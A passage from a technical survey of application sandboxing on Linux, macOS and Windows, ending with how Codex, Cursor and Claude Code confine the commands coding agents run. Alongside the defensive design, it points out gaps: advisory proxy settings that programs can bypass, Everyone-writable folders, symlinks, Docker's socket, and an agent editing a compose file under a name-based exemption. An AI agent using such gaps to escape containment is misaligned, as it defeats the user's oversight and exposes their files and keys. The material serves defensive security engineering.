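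Both studies sampled graphical apps and did not cover command-line programs, which include many coding agents. No comparable figures were found for Windows, and Pastukhova and colleagues note that studies of desktop sandboxing are scarce. AppContainer is probably uncommon among new packaged desktop apps on Windows, since Microsoft makes full trust the default for most of them.

### Flatpak, Snap and portals on Linux

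Most Linux desktops have no rules for individual apps, according to Privacy Guides' *Sandboxing Applications on Desktop Linux* (2022). Fedora, for instance, uses SELinux mainly to confine background services, whereas Android applies it to every app. A photo editor installed from Fedora's own packages therefore runs with all of the user's rights.

Flatpak and Snap are newer package formats that work across distributions and include a sandbox. Flatpak gives each app its own view of the file system, containing only certain folders. Snap relies mainly on AppArmor, a part of the Linux kernel that enforces rules about file paths. On distributions that don't use AppArmor, such as Fedora, most of Snap's protections are missing.

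A confined app can request access through portals, which are brokers that belong to the desktop environment. When Alice opens a photo, the editor contacts the file chooser portal. The desktop shows her a file picker that the editor can't control, and the system gives the editor access only to the file she selects. Blaede's *Flathub Safety* lists other portals for the camera, location, screenshots, printing and USB devices. The desktop environment decides how to ask the user.

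The picker looks like an ordinary Open dialog, so people may not realise that the app is sandboxed. A user on the forum of Flathub, the main store for Flatpak apps, reported in the thread *Sandboxing stopped* (2026) that every app could reach all files outside its sandbox. The reply suggested that the user had probably misunderstood and had been selecting files through the portal.

Some Flatpak apps can reach all of the user's files through static permissions, which the package's maintainer sets in advance. With the `home` permission, the editor can open Alice's photo directly, along with her tax return and nearly everything else in her home folder. The `host` permission also covers many files outside that folder. Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions* advises maintainers to use portals instead, or at least to request read-only access to one folder, such as the music folder.

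Portals help only if the app's code uses them. TheEvilSkeleton (2023), in *Overview of Flatpak's Permission Models*, points out that a text editor without portal support may need broad file access to be usable. The person who packages an app for Linux is often not its developer and so can't add the missing support.

### What Linux packages can reach

*A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022) compared 283 apps that were available as both Flatpaks and Snaps in September 2020. Of the Flatpak versions, 14.1 percent had access to the whole home folder and 27.6 percent had `host` access. Only four of these apps had read-only access. The paper counts all 41.7 percent as able to escape the sandbox, because an app that can change any file in the home folder can alter the settings of programs that run outside the sandbox.

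Snap's permission for the home folder excludes hidden files, where most programs keep their settings. The researchers therefore count only the 9.9 percent of Snaps that ran in "classic" mode, which has no confinement and requires the store's approval. They mention that some other Snaps could still replace programs that a user keeps in their home folder, but leave these cases out because they depend on the user. The gap between the two formats may be somewhat smaller than reported as a result.

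If an app needs a permission, both versions should normally have it. For about three quarters of the apps, the two versions differed in at least one broad group of permissions. The researchers manually tested most of the apps whose versions differed in file or network access to find out which version was wrong.

| Error | Flatpak | Snap |
|---|---|---|
| App lacks file access it needs | 10 | 7 |
| App has file access it doesn't need | 2 | 13 |
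| App lacks network access it needs | 9 | 0 |
| App has network access it doesn't need | 5 | 37 |

The Snap version of the game Mr. Rescue could read the player's home folder but worked just as well without that access. The Flatpak version of the password manager NordPass had too little access. It offered to import a file of passwords but could see only files inside its own sandbox, so the user had to move the file there first. Fifteen of the Snaps with unnecessary network access came from KDE, a large Linux software project, and all requested the same permissions, probably because someone had reused one list. The test can't detect mistakes that both versions share, so there are probably more errors than it found.

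hanako (2022), in *Flatpak is not a sandbox*, calls Flatpak's protection an illusion, while Dunlap and colleagues conclude that both formats improve security. They disagree less than this suggests. hanako considers the underlying sandboxing technology solid and objects to how little it isolates apps by default. The figures support that objection for about two fifths of the Flatpaks in the study, but the rest had real limits that an ordinary Linux program lacks.

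Within ten months of the study, about 30 percent of the apps had changed their permissions, mostly to narrower ones. The messaging app Signal, for instance, replaced access to the whole home folder with access to a few specific folders. According to Blaede, Flathub's reviewers now require a reason for every broad static permission and check any change to static permissions before an update reaches users. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison, so it is unclear how much the 41.7 percent has fallen.

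### The systems compared

Apple uses much of the same sandbox code on iPhones and Macs. The main difference, according to *Sandboxing on macOS*, is that all third-party iPhone apps must run in the sandbox. The table lists ordinary and confined programs separately for each system that allows both.

| System | Principal | Files open by default | Who grants exceptions | Compulsory? | Child programs |
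|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Unix account, including ordinary Linux programs | The user | All that the user may open | The file's owner or root | No sandbox | Same rights as the parent |
| Windows, ordinary program | The user | All that the user may open | The file's owner or an administrator | No sandbox | Same rights as the parent |
| Windows, AppContainer | The user and the app | The app's own data | The developer declares capabilities; the user selects files | No | Covered by default |
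| macOS, ordinary program | The user, and the app for protected data | The user's files outside protected folders | The user, through prompts | TCC only | Usually share the parent app's consent |
| macOS, App Sandbox | The user and the app | The app's container | The developer declares entitlements; the user selects files | Only in the Mac App Store | Covered; separate helpers have their own settings |
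| Linux, Flatpak or Snap | The user and the package | The app's own data, plus static permissions | The maintainer; the user, through portals and settings | No | Covered, unless a permission allows programs outside |
| Android | The app, separately for each user | The app's own data | The developer declares permissions; the user or Android grants them | Yes | Covered |
| iOS | The app | The app's container | The developer and Apple, through entitlements; the user | Yes | Apps normally can't start any |

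### Should confinement be compulsory?

The Mac figures suggest that few developers confine their programs unless they have to. An optional sandbox also doesn't protect Alice from programs that don't use it, and their developers may be careless or malicious. Both are reasons to make confinement compulsory on desktops, as it is on phones, but doing so would have drawbacks.

The first is compatibility. Blochberger and colleagues favour the sandbox but warn that forcing it on developers could rule out sophisticated features. On Linux, Dunlap and colleagues found slightly more apps with too little file access than with too much. They worry that frustrated users will switch to a version without a sandbox, which would leave them worse off than a slightly generous permission would. System file pickers solve much of this for photo editors, but less for backup programs and disk search tools, which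 have to read files that users don't select individually. Such programs would need broad exceptions, and users would have to judge which ones deserve them.

Plug-ins are harder to accommodate. If an editor loads another company's filter into its own process, the sandbox applies the same rules to both. The filter gets all the editor's rights and fails if it needs one the editor lacks. Developers can run plug-ins in separate helper processes with their own sandboxes, but existing plug-ins may need rewriting to work that way.

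Automation conflicts with isolation more directly, since its purpose is to make one program act on another. The most common of Apple's temporary exceptions to the sandbox lets an app script other apps. About 3 percent of sandboxed apps had it in 2019, and nearly 4 percent in 2024. Apps could publish a few specific functions for scripts to call, as some Android apps do for agents, but desktop users often automate programs in ways their developers did not foresee.

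People also object that compulsory confinement gives the platform owner too much control. Apple decides which entitlements exist and which App Store apps may have them. Microsoft has promised to keep Windows open to every developer and let users install any app. Yet baseline protection will let apps check a computer's settings, and WinFuture's *Baseline Protection* (2026) warns that apps could lock out people whose settings are too lax. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) names the game launcher Battle.net as one program that will receive the result. Someone who turns off a driver check to keep an old scanner working might be unable to play a game they have paid for.

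This objection applies more to app stores and remote checks than to sandboxes. Android confines every app but lets people install apps from anywhere, and Flatpak lets anyone run a store and lets users change an app's permissions. A desktop system could likewise confine programs by default and leave the final decision to the computer's owner. Criminals would persuade some people to switch the protection off, just as they persuade people to grant Android's accessibility permission. But a program would need the user's help to reach everything, which today it can do as soon as it starts.

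TCC avoids some of these problems. It restricts every program's access to certain data but leaves programs otherwise unconfined. Microsoft's planned consent prompts appear to follow the same approach, which makes sense for a system with millions of existing apps. But data outside the protected categories stays open, and for a developer this often includes source code and keys.

Mandatory sandboxing would help less with a coding agent than with a photo editor, because the agent needs to run compilers and other tools that are not packaged with it. Flatpak has a permission that lets a package run commands outside its sandbox, and some programming environments use it to run tools installed on the computer. An agent inside such an environment could use the same permission to run any command with all of Alice's rights.

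## Programs that restrict themselves on Unix-style systems

The compilers and scripts that a coding agent runs rarely come as packaged apps, so desktop app sandboxes mostly don't cover them. Unix-style systems also let a process confine itself by giving up some of its own rights. The process can't get them back, and in general neither can the processes it starts.

On Unix-style systems, whoever writes or starts a program can choose the rules that restrict its running process, usually without needing an administrator. With per-application isolation, the platform or the packager sets the rules for an installed app, and they apply every time it starts.

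A program that uses these mechanisms can do its sensitive work before giving up access. A PDF reader, for instance, can open a document, give up access to the network and all other files, and only then interpret the contents. If a malicious document then takes over the reader, the attacker gets only the rights that remain. The process must not be able to undo the change, because the attacker can make any request that the reader could.

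Most developer tools contain no code to restrict themselves. A launcher can do this for them by restricting itself and then replacing itself with the tool. The tool runs in the same process, so the restrictions still apply.

### The visible file system

The oldest mechanism, `chroot`, dates from 1979. It changes the folder that a process treats as its root directory. If the new root is `/srv/build`, the path `/etc/passwd` refers to `/srv/build/etc/passwd`, and ordinary paths can no longer reach anything outside `/srv/build`.

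Linux doesn't let ordinary processes call `chroot` because programs started later would inherit the changed root directory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*. A user could otherwise put their own list of users and passwords in a fake `/etc` and start a setuid program that trusts it.

`chroot` is not a security boundary against root, because it only changes how the kernel looks up paths. A root process can still mount disks, open devices and interfere with processes elsewhere on the machine, and can use these powers to get out. `chroot` is useful when a process calls it as root and gives up root straight afterwards, as OpenSSH's network process does after confining itself to an empty folder.

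FreeBSD introduced jails in 2000 to close these gaps. A jail has its own folder tree, and it also limits which network addresses its processes can use and which other processes they can see. Root inside a jail can't load code into the kernel or, by default, mount file systems. But normally only the host's administrator can create a jail, so jails suit long-running services better than commands that Alice starts many times an hour.

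Linux isolates processes with several kinds of namespace, each of which gives a group of processes its own version of one resource. A mount namespace has its own arrangement of folders, and a PID namespace has its own list of processes. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside until somebody adds one. Creating most kinds requires root privileges, but an ordinary process can first create a user namespace, where it counts as root, and use its privileges there to create the others.

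Bubblewrap, which Flatpak uses to build its sandboxes, starts with an empty folder tree and adds only the folders the user lists, either read-only or writable. If the user doesn't list the folder that holds Alice's private key, the key has no path inside the sandbox, so a program that tries to open it gets the same error as for a file that doesn't exist.

### System calls

On Linux, a process can use seccomp filters to restrict the system calls it makes. A filter is a small program that the kernel runs before each call. It receives the call's number and up to six arguments, also as numbers, and determines whether the call proceeds, fails or ends the process. A process can add filters but never remove them, and its children inherit them.

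This is enough to block whole operations, such as mounting a disk or inspecting another process's memory. It also works when the important detail is a number. For example, a program creating a socket passes a number for the kind of connection, so a filter can refuse internet connections and allow local ones.

Filters can't safely enforce rules about file paths. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address of the path, and the filter can't read the text at that address. The filter can pass the call to a supervisor, a separate process that reads the path and decides whether to allow the call. But if the supervisor approves, the kernel reads the path from memory again, and by then another thread of the program may have replaced the harmless path with that of a private key. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a sandbox for agents, avoids this race by leaving path rules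 to a different kernel mechanism. Even an unchanged path may not show which file will be opened, since it might lead through a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another path.

System call filters also don't catch operations made through io_uring, an interface that lets a program queue file and network operations in memory it shares with the kernel, without making the usual system call for each. A strict sandbox therefore blocks io_uring entirely.

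### Keeping setuid programs from restoring rights

A setuid program can undo a restriction because it runs with its owner's rights. A restriction can also endanger the setuid program. Suppose Alice installs a filter that makes every attempt to give up root appear to succeed without having any effect. If she then starts a setuid program that is designed to give up root before it handles her files, it would continue as root without detecting the failure.

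The Linux flag `no_new_privs`, introduced in 2012, deals with both problems. Once a process has set it, loading a new program can't give the process any right it didn't already have. If Alice's build script starts `sudo`, the kernel ignores the setuid bit, so `sudo` runs under Alice's user ID and fails. The process can't clear the flag, and its children inherit it. An ordinary user's process must have the flag set before it can install a seccomp filter.

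The flag only stops a process from gaining rights by loading a program. The process keeps the rights it already has, and it can still receive open files from other programs and send requests to services that already run as root. The flag disables a setuid helper inside a sandbox, but if the helper is converted into a service, as Boccassi proposed for polkit's password helper, the sandbox has to block the connection to it separately.

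### Paths and network ports

Landlock, which has been part of Linux since version 5.13, lets an ordinary process restrict its own access to files and network ports. The process first lists the kinds of action to refuse by default, such as writing files or making TCP connections. It then adds exceptions, each for a port or for a folder and everything below it. Finally, it enforces the rules on itself, after which it can add further restrictions but can't remove any.

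To identify a folder in a Landlock rule, a process passes the kernel an open file descriptor for the folder, not a text path. When the process later opens a file, the kernel finds the actual file and then checks the folders above it, so the path can't be swapped between the check and the opening. Landlock also blocks any move that would give the process more rights over a file. Every earlier set of rules and the ordinary permission check must also allow the access.

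Landlock has acquired its current abilities gradually. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the documentation by the feature's maintainer, numbers the versions of its interface.

| What a process can restrict | Interface version | Linux version |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, writing, running and creating files | 1 | 5.13 |
| TCP ports | 4 | 6.7 |
| Signals to outside processes, and local sockets without a file name | 6 | 6.12 |
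| Local sockets with a file name | 9 | 7.1 or 7.2 |
| UDP ports | 10 | 7.2 |
| Use of root's separate rights, and of namespaces | 12 | Probably 7.4 |

The last row is an inference. The October 2026 documentation includes the rules, but Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, did not list them among the changes for Linux 7.3, which came out that month. Version 7.4 was still a release candidate on 8 November, according to Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc2*.

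Landlock restricts only the kinds of action that a process lists, even on a newer kernel that could restrict more. This prevents a system update from breaking old programs, but a launcher written when Landlock only covered TCP will leave UDP open until somebody updates the launcher. When a new program runs on an old kernel, Salaün recommends that it enforce whatever restrictions the kernel supports and run anyway. That makes sense for a media player, which would otherwise have no protection, but a person who relies on a sandbox to contain an agent may prefer an error. Sandlock, for example, refuses to start on kernels older than 6.12.

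Landlock has gaps even on a new kernel. Its network rules specify ports but not computers, so a process allowed to use port 443 for web traffic can connect to any web server on that port. Landlock also can't yet stop a process from looking up a file's size or changing its permissions. An agent confined by Landlock alone couldn't read Alice's diary, but it could make the diary readable to Ben if he has access to the folders above it. Files that were already open when the process restricted itself also stay open.

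### Promises, open files and profiles

OpenBSD's `pledge` takes less work for developers to use. A program calls it to limit itself to named groups of operations, called promises, such as `rpath` for reading files by path and `inet` for internet connections. If the program later attempts anything else, the kernel normally kills it. A program can keep `rpath` while it loads its settings, then drop that promise before it handles untrusted data. It can also use a companion call, `unveil`, to list the paths that should stay visible to it.

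OpenBSD's `pledge` and `unveil` calls suit developers who know exactly what their own program does. They need more care in a launcher, because `pledge` restrictions don't automatically carry over when a process loads a different program. Unless the launcher separately specifies promises for the new program, that program starts without the old promises or the list of visible paths set by `unveil`.

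Capsicum, which Watson and colleagues presented in 2010 and FreeBSD adopted, comes closest to the capabilities that Hardy wanted. When a process enters capability mode, it can no longer refer to files, other processes or network addresses by their system-wide names. It can use only the files and connections it already has open, and it can limit each of these, for instance to reading. If it has a folder open, it can open files below that folder but not outside it. In this mode, `cat` could copy a file through the two connections the shell passed to it, without the rest of Alice's permissions.

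Capsicum removes ambient authority instead of limiting it with a list of rules, but existing programs routinely rely on that authority. A compiler looks for libraries by path, so it won't work in capability mode unless somebody rewrites it or opens the necessary folders for it. Capsicum has had little direct use outside FreeBSD, although Wang and Zheng call it the closest ancestor of their Linux sandbox.

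On macOS, a launcher can use Seatbelt, which checks each request against a profile, a file of rules in a specialised language. Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, which means Apple discourages developers from using it and may remove it. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland write in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Chrome still depends on it. They chose Seatbelt for the code editor Cursor because a profile covers a command and all its child processes. With Apple's App Sandbox, they would have had to sign every program an agent might run, and programs altered by the agent might have inherited Cursor's trust.

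Seatbelt profiles can also make exceptions inside a folder. Cursor's profile blocks changes to a project's Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) even when the agent can write to the rest of the project. A set of Landlock rules can't express this directly, because permission for a folder covers everything inside it.

### Confining a build command

Suppose Alice wants to run `make`, which builds her project, on Linux. It should be able to read the system's files and write to the project folder, and it should have no network. A launcher could combine the Linux mechanisms like this:

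```
close all open files except the terminal

bubblewrap:
    show /usr, /lib and /etc, read-only      # read the system
    show the project folder, writable        # write one folder
    add an empty, temporary /tmp and a minimal /dev
    create a new network namespace           # no network
    create a new process namespace           # hide other processes

no_new_privs:
    turn on                                  # setuid gives no rights

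Landlock:
    allow reading and running in /usr, /lib and /etc
    allow reading, writing and running in the project and /tmp
    allow reading and writing in /dev
    refuse other file access, all TCP and UDP,
        and local sockets outside the sandbox

seccomp:
    refuse mounting, new namespaces, inspecting other processes
        and io_uring

run make
```

Bubblewrap has to arrange the folders first because Landlock's file rules prevent a process from mounting anything. The filter comes last because it blocks calls that bubblewrap needs. Compilers need the temporary folder to store intermediate files and `/dev` to discard unwanted output. Wang and Zheng found that `make`, Python, Node and the test program pytest ran unmodified in their sandbox once it allowed access to such places. A build that downloads libraries would fail, so Alice would have to download them beforehand.

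Suppose a script in the project creates a symbolic link called `notes.txt` that points to Alice's private key. The sandbox allows this because the link is just a short piece of text in a writable folder. When `make` opens `notes.txt`, the kernel follows the link inside the sandbox's folder tree, where the key doesn't exist. With Landlock alone, the kernel would find the key but refuse access because it is outside the permitted folders. A harness that only compared the text of the path with the name of the project folder would have allowed the request.

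The link remains after the build. If Alice's backup program later follows it, the program opens the real key with all her rights and may copy the key somewhere less safe. The sandbox doesn't confine outside programs that process its output.

`make` starts a compiler, which may start other programs. Each child process inherits the namespaces, the filter, the Landlock rules and `no_new_privs`, so a script can't escape these restrictions by starting another shell or `sudo`. When the first process in the process namespace exits, the kernel ends all the others, so no child can keep running in the background.

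Suppose Alice belongs to the `docker` group, and a build script tries to connect through a local socket to Docker's background service, which runs as root. The attempt fails because bubblewrap has left out the folder that contains the socket. The new network namespace wouldn't have blocked the connection, because programs find the socket through a path in the file system. If Alice had made the whole disk visible as read-only, the script could have connected, since sending a request through a socket doesn't count as writing to the disk. `no_new_privs` wouldn't have helped either, because the service already has root's rights.

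Landlock can block a program from connecting to Docker's socket only on recent kernels. The Linux kernel documentation's page *Landlock* for version 7.0 lists no rule for sockets that have a file name, but Salaün's June 2026 edition, for version 7.2, does. A seccomp filter can't block Docker's socket specifically, because the socket's path is in the program's memory, which the filter can't read. The filter could block all local sockets, but some build tools use them to communicate with each other.

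The table shows what should happen if Alice uses only one of the two main mechanisms, together with `no_new_privs`, and the launcher restricts everything it can.

| Attempt by the build | Bubblewrap | Landlock on Linux 7.0 | Landlock on Linux 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the private key through a link | No such file | Refused | Refused |
| Become root with `sudo` | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Connect to Docker's service | No such file | Succeeds | Refused |
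| Send data by UDP | No connection | Succeeds | Refused |
| Change the permissions of a photograph | No such file | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Bubblewrap does better in this example, but it depends on Alice listing the right folders. Landlock provides a second check if she lists too many.

### The risk of user namespaces

Some security specialists object to user namespaces, the kernel feature that makes bubblewrap convenient and that rootless Docker also uses. User namespaces let ordinary programs call kernel code that only root could once reach, such as the code for mounting file systems or configuring firewalls. Kernel developers could often assume that callers of this code were already trusted. A bug in it may now let any program in Alice's account, including one running outside a sandbox, become root on the whole machine.

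Distributions have responded differently. Debian didn't let ordinary users create user namespaces by default until 2021. Ubuntu uses AppArmor to decide which programs may create them. According to *Sandboxing* in the Claude Code documentation, the default policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. An administrator can add a profile that exempts bubblewrap but not the commands it runs. This exemption is narrower than letting every program create namespaces, but any program in Alice's account can still start bubblewrap.

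A sandbox can also stop the program inside it from creating more namespaces. A seccomp filter can do this by checking the older system call for starting a process, which passes the request for a namespace as a number. The newer call, `clone3`, puts the request in memory, where the filter can't read it, so the filter has to block `clone3` entirely and rely on programs to fall back on the older call. Landlock's new rules for namespaces and for root's separate rights avoid this problem. Salaün recommends using both kinds of rules together, since restricting only one would leave some of the extra kernel code within reach.

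The objection is a good reason not to give every program unrestricted use of user namespaces. It is a weaker argument against a sandbox that creates its namespaces once and then blocks the creation of more, because the confined program gains little new access to the kernel. If a distribution forbids user namespaces completely, Landlock and seccomp still work, with the gaps shown in the table.

### One kernel for everything

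Jails, namespaces, filters, Landlock, `pledge`, Capsicum and Seatbelt all rely on the host's kernel to enforce their rules. An attacker who takes control of the kernel can ignore all of them, so combining several does not protect against a kernel flaw that the confined program can still reach.

The protective code can itself contain such flaws. In September 2026, Linux developers fixed an error in Landlock in which the kernel used memory after releasing it, according to Kernel Dispatch's *Linux kernel updates* (2026). The following month, they fixed several faults in mount namespaces, including some that could reveal files hidden beneath a mounted folder, according to Kernel Dispatch's *Linux kernel* (2026). Neither report mentions an attack on an actual sandbox.

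AI tools are now speeding up both the discovery and the repair of kernel flaws. Torvalds, who leads Linux development, attributed much of the work in the November release candidate to AI-driven fixes. One developer had told him that fixes for BPF, a part of the kernel, were arriving faster than new reports, but Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. Alice benefits only after she installs the updates.

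A strict seccomp filter, like the one Android applies to its apps, reduces the danger in the meantime. But a compiler needs many system calls, so a filter that lets it work leaves much of the kernel exposed. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats that Sandlock is meant to stop, and recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers on one machine.

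## Sandboxes for agents that run commands

Alice could plan a sandbox for `make` because she knew what the build needed. A coding agent chooses its commands as it works. To fix one failing test, it might search the project with Git, install a library with a package manager, compile the code and run a Python script it had just written. These programs read settings and libraries from many folders that nobody listed before the task began. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) gives a reason to contain agents: unlike traditional applications, they often generate their behaviour while running.

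An agent's developer who used an ordinary app sandbox would have to declare the access needed by every tool a programmer might use. The companies behind the coding agents Codex, Cursor and Claude Code chose similar compromises instead. Their sandboxes let a command read nearly everything the user can but write only to the project and a few other places, and they limit its network access. A command needs an exception for any further access.

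### What Windows offered

OpenAI's Codex could use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, but Windows had nothing comparable for an agent. Wiesen, one of the engineers, recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (May 2026) that in September 2025 Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restrictions. The team considered three existing Windows features before building its own sandbox.

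AppContainer would have isolated Codex strongly, but Wiesen concludes that it suits a much narrower kind of program, one whose developers know exactly what it needs to access. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, build tools and any other program the model calls.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop. It runs almost any software and has a stronger boundary than AppContainer. However, Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the tools already installed. A separate desktop would have needed its own setup and a way to pass files in and out. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

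The third option was integrity levels, the labels that stop a less trusted process from changing more trusted objects. Codex could have run at the low level, with the project folder relabelled as low so that it could write there. This did not require an administrator. But the label would have let every low-integrity process on the computer write to the folder, provided the ordinary permissions also allowed it. Programs usually run at this level because they are not trusted, so untrusted programs could have changed Alice's source code.

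### Two checks for every write

OpenAI based its sandbox on a write-restricted token, a kind of access token that carries an additional list of identities. When a process with this token reads a file, Windows makes only the ordinary permission check. When the process tries to write, Windows also requires at least one identity on the list to have permission.

Codex creates an identity for this purpose, called `sandbox-write`, which doesn't belong to any person. It adds entries for this identity to the access control lists of Alice's files. These entries let `sandbox-write` change the project folder and any other folders she has chosen, but deny it write access to the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders. The restricted list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, a built-in Windows group.

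| What the agent tries to change | Alice's identity | The restricted list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source file in the project | Allowed | `sandbox-write` has access | Succeeds |
| The project's `.git` folder | Allowed | An entry denies `sandbox-write` | Fails |
| Her tax return, outside the project | Allowed | No identity on the list has access | Fails |
| A folder that Everyone may change | Allowed | Everyone has access | Succeeds |

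The `.git` folder needs protection because it can hold Git hooks. If the agent could add one, the hook would run with all of Alice's rights the next time she used Git outside the sandbox. Saving a commit also writes to `.git`, so it needs an exception to the rule.

The last row of the table shows a gap in the sandbox. Both checks succeed even if the folder is far from the project. OpenAI probably kept Everyone on the list because ordinary programs rely on system objects that grant access to that group. According to *Windows*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, Codex warns users about such folders and suggests removing Everyone's write access where appropriate. Until Alice does that, the sandbox can't fully protect those folders.

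The design also makes the sandbox's rules depend on the access control lists of real files. Updating those lists can take a long time in a large project, and so can changing the rules later. On a Mac, Codex can generate a new Seatbelt profile instead. The entries added to the lists do little harm outside the sandbox, because nothing else uses the `sandbox-write` identity.

### Advisory and enforced network limits

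The first version of the sandbox needed no administrator rights, which was one of the team's goals. Its access token restricted writes well enough but gave the team no good way to block network connections. Windows Firewall could block them, but adding firewall rules generally requires administrator rights.

The developers therefore used environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. Many development tools check these variables for the address of a proxy, a server that relays their web traffic. Codex supplied an address where nothing was listening, so the tools' requests failed. It used similar settings to block Git, and it placed dummy versions of two remote-login tools where the shell would find them before the real ones.

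Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because it works only on programs that follow the settings. A program that opens its own connection bypasses them. Malicious code would do this deliberately, but many harmless programs also contain their own networking code. OpenAI considered this weakness serious enough to give up its goal of avoiding elevation.

The team then needed a firewall rule that covered the agent's commands and nothing else. Windows Firewall offered several ways to select traffic, and none of them worked while the commands ran under Alice's account:

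| What the rule selects | Problem |
|---|---|
| The `sandbox-write` identity | The firewall can't match identities on a restricted list |
| The program `codex.exe` | Git and Python, which Codex starts, could still connect |
| The program `python.exe` | Alice's own Python programs would lose their connections too |
| Alice's account | Her browser and everything else would go offline |
| A port or an address | Other programs use the same ports, and the agent could use different ones |

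Firewall rules could be limited to a user account, so OpenAI gave the agent's commands their own accounts. Codex now creates two, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the first. The commands still run with a write-restricted token, which now belongs to one of these accounts. This resembles the second principal that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for unrelated work, except that Alice doesn't have to log in and out.

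### One administrator prompt

Creating accounts and firewall rules changes the whole machine, so the stronger sandbox needs an administrator's approval at setup. A separate program does the privileged work, while the main program, `codex.exe`, keeps running with ordinary rights. After setup, the agent's commands can run in the sandbox without elevation. The approval is necessary, unlike many of the prompts that Chen and colleagues traced to misplaced settings files.

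Windows normally prevents one user from opening another's profile, so the new sandbox accounts couldn't read Alice's files. The setup program gives these accounts read access to her profile and, where necessary, to the folders that hold Windows and its programs. This can take a while, so it runs in the background. Ben's profile isn't among the folders Wiesen lists, so it should stay private.

Starting a command also became more complicated, because `codex.exe` runs as Alice and Windows wouldn't reliably let it start a process with a restricted token from another account. Instead, `codex.exe` starts a small runner program under the sandbox account. The runner creates a restricted copy of its own token and uses it to start the command. Codex encrypts the sandbox accounts' passwords and stores them where those accounts can't read them. Otherwise, a command in the offline account might be able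 to sign in to the online one.

If Alice declines the administrator prompt, or her employer doesn't allow new accounts or firewall rules, Codex can fall back on the first version, which OpenAI calls the unelevated sandbox and describes as weaker. It limits writes in the same way, but its network limits are only advisory. Companies with the strictest controls on their laptops may therefore get the weaker protection, unless their IT departments approve the stronger version's setup.

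Both versions also run commands on a private desktop by default, to separate them from the windows on Alice's screen. User Account Control does much the same with its prompts.

Microsoft has since started to provide some of what was missing. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) announced a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, which let developers declare what files and network access an agent may have and have Windows enforce the limits. The announcement names Wiesen as one of the partners testing it. In *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, Millward (2026) reported in October that the feature had become generally available. However, OpenAI's instructions for Codex on Windows describe OpenAI's own sandbox.

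### Cursor and Claude Code

At Cursor, Betts and colleagues also considered several designs. On the Mac, they ruled out containers, which would have run only Linux programs, and virtual machines, which started too slowly and used too much memory. On Linux, they combined Landlock and seccomp themselves because existing tools that did this didn't support `.cursorignore`, a file in which users list what the agent must not see. Cursor replaces each listed file with a locked copy inside the sandbox, and finding all the listed files is the slowest part of the setup.

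On Windows, Cursor ran its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows. Betts and colleagues explain that most of Windows's own sandboxing features were designed for browsers and don't support general development tools. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, which announced a new approval system in May 2026, still listed Windows support only through WSL2.

Anthropic's Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2 to sandbox the commands it runs. When it runs directly on Windows, its commands have no sandbox. An earlier version of the Claude Code documentation described native Windows support as planned.

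Claude Code also sets proxy variables, but it blocks connections that bypass the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each site's name against a list. On Linux, a sandboxed command has its own network namespace with no outside connection. On the Mac, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. A program that ignores the variables can't connect at all, whereas in Codex's first version it would have got through. As a result, most database drivers and some other tools fail even when Alice has approved the site they need.

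The table compares the defaults in the current documentation, with Cursor in its recommended mode.

| | Codex | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes | Yes, for commands that can run in it | No |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap | Landlock and seccomp, or bubblewrap as a fallback | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter |
| Windows | Separate accounts and firewall rules | The Linux sandbox in WSL2, as of May 2026 | Only in WSL2 |
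| Reading | Almost everything | Almost everything | Almost everything |
| Writing | The project and temporary folders | The project and temporary folders | The project and a temporary folder |
| Network | Blocked until the user allows it | A built-in list of development sites | Each new site needs approval |

Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a standard setting that lets agents reach a long list of sites, including GitHub, Google and the main package collections. The "deny" default in Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* is easy to misread because it applies only to sites without a rule. The list of permitted sites lets most installations work without a prompt, but it also gives an agent many places to send data.

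All three sandboxes protect certain files inside the project. In Claude Code, these include the settings that the agent loads, because a command that could edit them could grant itself more rights. Cursor also protects its settings from sandboxed commands. But a project can include its own Cursor `sandbox.json` file, which takes priority over the user's except where an administrator's policy or a built-in rule applies. Cursor normally combines the sites that the two files permit, so a stranger's project could add sites to the list. Claude Code ignores some risky settings when they come from a project, such as an instruction to turn off all file restrictions.

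### What stays outside

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic, its built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do hooks and local MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent more tools. If Alice adds a rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading her diary, `cat diary.txt` will fail, but the built-in Read tool follows separate permission rules, which she may not have changed.

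Alice can put everything behind one boundary by running all of Claude Code in a container, in a virtual machine or through the standalone version of its sandbox. Anthropic considers the command sandbox alone insufficient for an unattended agent.

The products also let commands that can't work inside the sandbox run outside it. Docker, for example, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so Alice may exempt `docker compose`, which starts containers according to a file in the project. The exemption covers the command by name, so the agent can edit the file to change what the command does and then run it with Alice's full access.

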